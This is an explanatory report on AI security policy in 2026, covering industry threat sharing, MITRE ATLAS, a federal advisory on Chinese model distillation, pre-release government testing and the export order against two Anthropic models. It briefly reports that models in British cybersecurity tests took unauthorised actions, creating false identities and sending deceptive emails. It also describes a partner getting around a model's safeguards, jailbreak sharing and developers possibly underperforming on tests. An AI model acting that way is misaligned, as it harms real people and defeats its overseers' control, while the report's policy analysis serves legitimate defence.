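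The legal protection for sharing does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists and competitive plans, under the U.S. Code's *§ 1507. Construction and preemption*. A developer could probably name the few accounts that attacked it, but a list of everyone who had asked about hacking would look more like a customer list. If developers all agreed not to serve a particular customer, that could look like a boycott, even if they all suspected the customer of an attack.

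Warnings about unreleased models are harder still. A developer might want to warn its rivals that its next model can find flaws in a common type of software, so they can prepare. The developer can share the flaws because they are vulnerabilities, but sharing the model's release date and full abilities would reveal its competitive plans. The exemption also applies only to cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover sharing information about a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

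If the law lapsed, these exchanges would not automatically become illegal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but that advice doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping sales staff out of the meetings, limiting the exchange to technical details and letting each company decide for itself how to respond.

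## How AI companies warn each other, and the 2026 advisory on model copying

The largest American AI developers exchange some security warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they support. The nonprofit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI and collects incident reports from any organisation willing to send one. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale, a complaint AI companies had been making since February.

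### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most capable models. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

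The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be responsible and how they work.
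- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

If one member's testers find a prompt that gets its model to help plan an attack on a water system, the other five can try the same prompt on their own models and train them to refuse it. The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, all for safety or security, so a recipient may not use a rival's warning to build a better product.

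The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the specialists on each risk receive only information they can act on. A chatbot that tells customers the wrong refund policy, for example, would be out of scope. Antitrust law also limits what members can tell each other.

The agreement's small membership is probably a bigger limit. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any bank, hospital or utility. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum said it would try sharing with other leading AI developers first and might later build channels to governments. It still had six members in June.

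According to that update, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the shared material to develop test data and advice on requests that could serve either a researcher or an attacker. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no count or example, even though a yearly total of warnings would reveal little to an attacker. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone enforces it.

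### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's staff argue that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, and then design rules that do none of them well.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, by a deadline | Once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among many participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
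| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing damage |
| Main participants | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

In the water-system example, the developer shares information when it warns its rivals about the wording before anyone has misused it. If an attacker later uses that wording to shut down a treatment plant, the developer may be legally required to report the incident. It responds by closing the attacker's account, repairing the safeguard and helping the utility's investigators.

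The Forum wants the sharing of near misses to stay voluntary, and it warns lawmakers against rules that would require a company to file a report whenever it shares a warning. A company that expects an investigation after every warning will send fewer. But the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report, and under its approach officials would learn of a near miss only if a developer chose to tell them. Aviation, one of the industries the Forum wants to learn from, has a partial solution. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and NASA publishes the lessons without the pilots' names.

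The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop. Its director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in June that the government should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, especially about model copying. His preference for existing channels favours his own organisation, but the slow progress of the government's AI-ISAC gives his position some support.

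### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE's catalogue is called ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. Both sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). ATLAS also includes countermeasures and case studies.

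ATLAS contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to a copy of MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reported 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November. Some of the additions concern AI agents, and MITRE developed a group of these with the security company Zenity. MITRE also now rates the evidence for each technique. The lowest rating, "feasible", means that researchers have made the technique work in a laboratory, so a hospital can treat it as less urgent than one that criminals already use.

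One ATLAS entry covers access through a model's inference API, which lets customers' software send questions to the model and get answers back. Any paying customer has this access, so an attacker may not have to break in. Suppose a company sells its fraud filter to banks as an online service. Someone with a stolen bank login could submit invented payments and learn which ones the filter blocks. To make this harder, the company can limit how many queries each account sends and return "review this payment" instead of an exact risk score. ATLAS lists both kinds of countermeasure.

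MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and in return their organisation can join a group that receives anonymised data on other incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024). This discourages companies from collecting warnings without contributing any. It may work less well for a small utility, which has nothing to submit if it hasn't recognised an attack on its AI.

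A useful record identifies the AI components and users affected, what the victim knows about the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack. The scheme stores this in a standard format called STIX, which many security programs can already read. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) compares the scheme with CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that MITRE also runs. Unlike CVE entries, which anyone can read, the incident records go only to trusted contributors.

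According to MITRE, the scheme came out of a wider MITRE project with 16 collaborators, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the banks' sharing center, FS-ISAC. Microsoft was the only one of the Forum's six members on the list. Banks that run AI and the developers that build the most capable models have therefore mostly joined different schemes. A bank could report a flaw in an OpenAI model to MITRE without the report reaching the Forum, unless someone passed it on.

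The agencies organised much of their September advisory around ATLAS, so it is clearly in use. The incident-sharing scheme is harder to judge because MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received or how many organisations get the data. In May, MITRE (2026) described faster reporting on new attacks and software for rehearsing them, starting with hidden instructions aimed at a company's chatbot.

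### What AI companies reported about copying

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Developers often distill their own large models to make smaller ones that cost less to run, and they sometimes authorise others to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes these uses from adversarial distillation, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities without permission.

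OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published complaints about such copying in February 2026. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

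Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but the low average may help explain why copying is hard to spot one account at a time. An investigator has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending related questions or share payment details. If the copier also splits its requests among several AI companies, each company sees only part of the pattern.

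Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were responding by sharing information on copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. Copying through fraudulent accounts fits reasonably well into the agreement's category of threats, which includes unauthorised access.

The White House took up the complaint on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration also promised to share what it knew with AI companies, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.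 In the summer Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The advisory of September 8

The NSA, CISA and FBI then published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (advisory AA26-251A, 2026). Unlike the joint guides on securing AI, it names the organisations it accuses. It says six companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

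| Company | Period given | American models copied | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
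| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through many accounts, cloud services and resellers that hid who was asking. They also got around rules that bar customers in China. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory describes four practices missing from ATLAS, mostly ways the companies organised and paid for their access.

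Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. It later accused Alibaba too, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. StepFun and Z.AI appear to be the new names. The advisory also adds lists of models, details of what each company wanted, and the judgment that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying.

The agencies don't explain how they know most of this. They may have intercepted messages, received account records from AI companies, or both. The source affects how much weight the advisory deserves, because a finding based mainly on Anthropic's records would largely repeat Anthropic's accusation. SecureWorld reports that the advisory relies on industry disclosures for its claim that resellers managed tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once.

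The agencies say that DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed, though it updated both later that year and could have used the copied answers then.

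The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt. Learning from that model is very different from opening false accounts to reach a restricted one. These look like drafting errors, and they don't disprove that the campaigns happened, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists closely, which is unfortunate in a document that makes serious accusations.

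The agencies also call DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Their only cited source for the figure is DeepSeek's technical report, and they offer no estimate of the true cost. They have even less support for calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work. The number of requests shows that the companies wanted the data, but measuring its contribution would require comparing models trained with and without it.

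### Three recommendations to AI companies

The agencies' first recommendation is to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use all their paid capacity. A hospital that runs thousands of patient letters through a model on its first day would look much the same, so the provider also needs to check who owns the account and what prompts it sends.

The agencies also advise AI companies to alter their models' answers to suspected copiers without telling the copiers, who would otherwise switch accounts. A company could have the model shorten its reasoning, vary its style or reach the same correct result by another route, which would make the answers less useful for training. It should tell legitimate safety researchers about such changes.

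The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 business accounts belong to copiers, and its filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the other accounts. About 1,000 honest customers would then get altered answers, or about 11 for every copier caught. A change of style would hardly hurt them, but shorter reasoning could hurt a bank that uses the model to review suspicious payments, and the bank might blame its own software. It would be safer to alter only style until a person has reviewed the account.

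Finally, the agencies call for AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share intelligence and piece together activity that each sees only part of. The Frontier Model Forum already gives some competing AI companies a way to do this, although SecureWorld says they have no established one. Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run large cloud services. But the Forum doesn't include the independent resellers or SpaceXAI, whose Grok models the agencies list among the targets.

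SecureWorld is right that the advisory doesn't say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection it would have. Because the 2015 law may not cover accounts that only broke the terms of service, companies would be safest sharing details of false identities and stolen payment cards. A reseller has another reason not to take part, because it may earn money from the accounts it would have to report.

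### What the FBI adds

AI companies can see the prompts sent from an account, but they often can't see who controls it. The FBI can find out, for example by getting a warrant for a reseller's payment records. It is also the lead agency for counterintelligence inside the United States, so it can investigate whether a foreign government directed a copying campaign. Breaking a company's terms of use is usually a civil matter, but opening accounts under false names or paying with stolen cards may be a crime. An advisory requires much less proof than a prosecution, in which the accused companies' lawyers could challenge the evidence.

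Companies can reach the FBI through its Internet Crime Complaint Center or one of its more than 50 field offices. In their August 2026 advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, the NSA and FBI ask victims for the date, time and place of the incident, the equipment involved, the number of people affected and a person to contact. These questions suit a break-in at a power company better than model copying, which may involve thousands of accounts over many months and no damaged equipment. An AI company would probably do better to contact an agent who already knows its systems.

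InfraGard is the FBI's best-known standing link with infrastructure companies. It began in Cleveland in 1996 and connects FBI field offices with individual members from industries such as banking and energy. The bureau vets members, who receive warnings, attend local meetings and get to know agents before an emergency. In 2022 a hacker got through the vetting by posing as a company's chief executive, then offered the contact details of more than 80,000 members for sale.

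A national security memo that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026 also tells the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The stated purpose of these relationships is to get advanced models to national security staff sooner, rather than to exchange warnings. The memo assigns work on preventing theft and copying to officials including the defense secretary and the NSA's director.

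Even so, a company that supplies the FBI will know whom to call when it is attacked, but it may hesitate to tell an important customer about an embarrassing weakness in its product.

### China's reply and the commercial objection

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed the White House's April accusations as "pure slander". On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce said the advisory had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reported.

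The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the agencies accept this too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups commonly distill other AI systems for legitimate work. It also reports that authors, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training models on their work illegally. An American developer that defends its own use of other people's writing is in an awkward position when it objects to others learning from its models' answers.

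The agencies' complaint is largely about how the companies got access, and the ministry's reported defense of distillation doesn't address false accounts or hidden identities. Anthropic gave specific numbers on the copying of its models seven months before the advisory, and OpenAI and Google also reported copying of theirs. All three have an interest in the accusation, but the public evidence makes it likely that at least some of the six accused companies copied models on a large scale. There is much less evidence about the Chinese government's role. SecureWorld noted that the agencies present official awareness of the copying as an inference and offer no direct evidence that Beijing directed it.

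The warning serves commercial interests. American officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs the country's AI companies billions of dollars in profits each year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The agencies describe the copying as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is partly an economic concern. The accusation also helps those who want tighter limits on chip sales to China. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank's argument for government action, cites Anthropic's finding that large-scale distillation still requires a lot of computing power, so export controls could restrict it.

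A warning can benefit companies financially and still describe a real danger. Meserole argues that copying is a security risk because a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the student for anyone to download, no company can stop criminals from using it by closing their accounts. He considers small operators in water, energy and health care especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore.

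Meserole supports this partly with a report that attackers have used DeepSeek's models. The report shows that criminals find the models useful, but not that the abilities they use came from Claude or GPT. DeepSeek's engineers also developed much of their technology themselves. To test the argument, researchers could compare how well the six companies' models find software flaws, and how often they refuse harmful requests, before and after the alleged copying.

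The harm to critical sectors is therefore still mostly a forecast. WaterISAC (2026) passed the advisory to water utilities two days after its release. A utility can't detect copying at an AI company, but it can ask its suppliers which model their products use, who built that model and how they tested its safeguards.

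## Early government access to models and discoveries

The September advisory on copying concerned models already on the market. Since 2024, the largest American AI developers have also let the government test some models before release. In late 2026, two of them told the government about weaknesses in widely used encryption before telling the public. These arrangements are officially voluntary, but in June 2026 the government restricted two Anthropic models so broadly that the company took them offline.

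### CAISI's testing agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They later renegotiated the agreements to fit CAISI's new directives, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) joined on May 5, 2026, and agreed to open unreleased models to national security testing, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). The agreements also provide for tests after release, when users may have found new ways around a model's safeguards.

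CAISI's own tests are unclassified. To measure hacking ability, testers could give a model an old version of a program with a known flaw and see whether the model finds the flaw and writes working attack code. Nuclear risks are harder to test because the people who can recognise a dangerous answer work with classified information.

CAISI can reach specialists through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a task force its predecessor set up in November 2024. The founding members included the Pentagon's AI office and ten Energy Department laboratories. According to NIST, the task force covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agencies develop test methods together and run joint exercises in which specialists try to make a model behave dangerously.

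CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the center had no permanent head and that Collin Burns, an AI researcher, had been forced out in April after four days in charge. The center's leadership matters to developers because they give it access to their most valuable products before release.

Testing can also cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models under similar voluntary arrangements, disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).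 The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls.

### How Executive Order 14409 sets up early access

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 convinced many officials that they needed to see such models sooner. The White House planned to sign an order in late May that would have given the government up to 90 days of access. It called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). President Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a similar order that cut the period to 30 days.

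Much of the order is about defending computer systems. It directs agencies to strengthen their own networks, prosecutors to prioritize hacking done with AI, and the Treasury to form the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

Section 3, which sets up early access, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold.

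The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, as well as other defense officials where appropriate. NIST, which houses CAISI, was consulted on the system's design, but the director is not required to consult it on these decisions. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development.

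If the model is covered, the order lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come later. If the government had access for the full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks before the public did, public release would come 44 days after the government's access began. The terms of access have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.

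The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. A power company chosen as a partner could use the model to find flaws in its control software before criminals have a model as capable. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise the government to make developers get a license or other permission before they build or release a model. The clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, and another part of the order leaves their existing legal powers intact. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

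### The framework nobody outside may read

A White House official announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. The official still would not describe it, telling reporters that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

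Officials went over the framework with companies at the White House the next day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part and want to review models that are nearly ready for release.

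The largest developers have probably accepted the framework in principle, but their exact commitments are unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft as a participant. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements.

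The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. The government does not appear to have named any model it has reviewed under the framework, so outsiders can't tell how often the NSA's director has found a model to be covered, or whether a review has led a developer to change one.

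At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord with the White House. It commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

Ten days after President Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to selected organisations. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for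 everyone that evening.

Sacks gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get around Fable's safeguards and make the model work as a "cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law as a last resort when the company refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

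Anthropic described the problem as much smaller. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it had seen the technique find only a few simple, known flaws, which other public models could find without any such technique. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so applying the same standard to all of them would halt nearly all new releases.

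Public evidence doesn't show which account is right, because the government has not published the demonstration that alarmed it. The two sides had already clashed earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, which made it easier to see as a punishment. But the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too.

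Commerce based the letter on two legal powers. One, in a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence services but no precedent for using it as grounds to restrict every foreigner.

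The main legal question is whether using a model counts as an export. A customer in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of their software is not an export if they don't transfer the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

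The Commerce Department could argue that giving foreign users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can use distillation to extract the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument because the department's rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the question, so the government could try the same method again.

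The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had added safeguards that CAISI tested before their release, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to give the government early access to future models and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

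Some customers found that the new safeguards made coding tasks more restricted and blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A defender who asks a model to repair flawed code often sends the same request as an attacker looking for the flaw, so a filter that stops attackers will sometimes stop defenders too.

### How voluntary is it?

Critics on both the left and right call the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on June 26, the day OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news". The government cleared a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center, a liberal think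 tank, sees the order to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that refuses a request.

Anthropic worked with the American and British governments to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. By Sacks' account, it got into trouble for refusing to withdraw the model afterwards. The case shows that a developer that takes part in testing may still receive a formal order if it refuses an informal request. Because Anthropic did take part, the case is not evidence that the government punishes developers for staying out of the framework.

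Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. A developer has a legal right to refuse, but will find it hard to do so if it is about to sell shares or wants federal customers.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through an open process, set out in law and based on technical facts. This process would formally be less voluntary than the present one, but it might protect developers more in practice, because they could see the standard, respond to the evidence and appeal.

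### Weaknesses in encryption

Early access can also cover a model's discoveries. Encryption scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it, and related methods prove who sent a message. Banks use both to protect payments, and water utilities rely on them when engineers adjust pumps from home. If someone finds a mathematical shortcut that breaks an encryption method, every product that uses the method becomes less secure, even if its code has no errors.

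On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had produced the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the American post-quantum standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to those standards. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards.

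The other findings, which neither company has published, are about encryption that people use today. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, the companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

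On December 2, before the public knew why, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum encryption. The United States also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's December report on the British response. The agency also explained that Anthropic's lattice papers were a separate matter, which was useful because the two announcements came within a week of each other.

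| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | Everyone, in full |
| By December 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI report weaknesses in current encryption | US officials |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster switch | Operators of sensitive US networks, and the public, without the technical reason |
| Early December (exact day not public) | The US briefs Britain | British cyber officials |
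| December 5 | The companies issue their joint statement | Everyone, without algorithms or methods |

Neither company has said whether it used the June framework, which covers access to models rather than their discoveries. It is also unclear which other governments received a briefing, though a German hospital or a Japanese bank may use the same algorithms as an American one.

Withholding the details makes sense for now. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer or a foreign government might do so too, and would know where to look if an algorithm were named. Ordinary coordinated disclosure works because one maker can repair its product and then publish the flaw, but thousands of makers have to replace a weak encryption algorithm, which takes years.

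Operators can also act without knowing which algorithms are weak, because they know to move to the post-quantum standards. A bank can list every system that uses encryption and ask each supplier when it will support those standards, but it can't tell which systems to change first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, while a utility with 15-year-old pump controllers may have to buy new equipment.

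The silence also leaves room for rumors. Investors were trying to work out which systems were at risk because the statement had not named any. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

### What defenders gain from early access

Early access to a new model gives defenders a head start. If attackers and defenders get it on the same day, the attackers have an advantage, because they can write an attack in hours, while defenders have to get a repair to every customer.

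Suppose a trusted partner uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in a water utility's remote-access program. If the program's maker needs 20 days to write and test a fix, it will finish before the public gets the model on day 30. But a utility that can stop its pumps for updates only once every three months may still be exposed for weeks after the release. Thirty days of early access therefore helps software makers more than it helps the operators of old machinery.

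The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and is not meant to restrict them after release, according to Axios. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models and have little reason to show them to the NSA first. CAISI can test these models only once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Any head start from early access to American models therefore lasts only until an open model matches their capabilities.

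### Secret thresholds and favored partners

Small developers object that they can't plan around a threshold they aren't allowed to see. A company that trains a model for finding software flaws needs to know months ahead whether to set aside 30 days for a review. The order lets it ask the government, but officials decide how much of their assessment to share. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know its contents, Nolan reported.

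Only the test questions need to stay secret, to prevent cheating. The government could publish the rest of the framework, including who reviews a model, what the developer has to hand over and how the developer can challenge a decision. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to go further and move oversight to a civilian agency.

Early access can also give the chosen partners an advantage over their rivals. A large bank that gets a model a month early can repair its systems while smaller banks wait, and a security company with early access can advertise products that others can't yet match. Without published criteria for choosing partners, officials could also favor political friends. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which one party's national committee gets a model before an election and the other party's doesn't. There is no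 evidence that this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did.

Defenders of the system can argue that a short list is safer, since each new partner adds another way for the model to leak. Many benefits also reach organisations that are not on the list. If one power company finds a flaw in a common controller, the maker's fix protects every customer. Relying on such fixes is probably the best option for a rural hospital whose staff have no time to use a frontier model, though it doesn't help with flaws in software that only the hospital runs.

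### Would the NSA keep the flaws for itself?

The NSA's two jobs, protecting sensitive American networks and breaking into foreign ones, can conflict because breaking in requires flaws that nobody has repaired. Section 3 lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered and gives the government early access to tools that find such flaws. An agency in that position may be tempted to keep the most useful flaws secret.

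For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft only when it feared that the tool had been stolen, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Many computers still lacked the fix two months later, when attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

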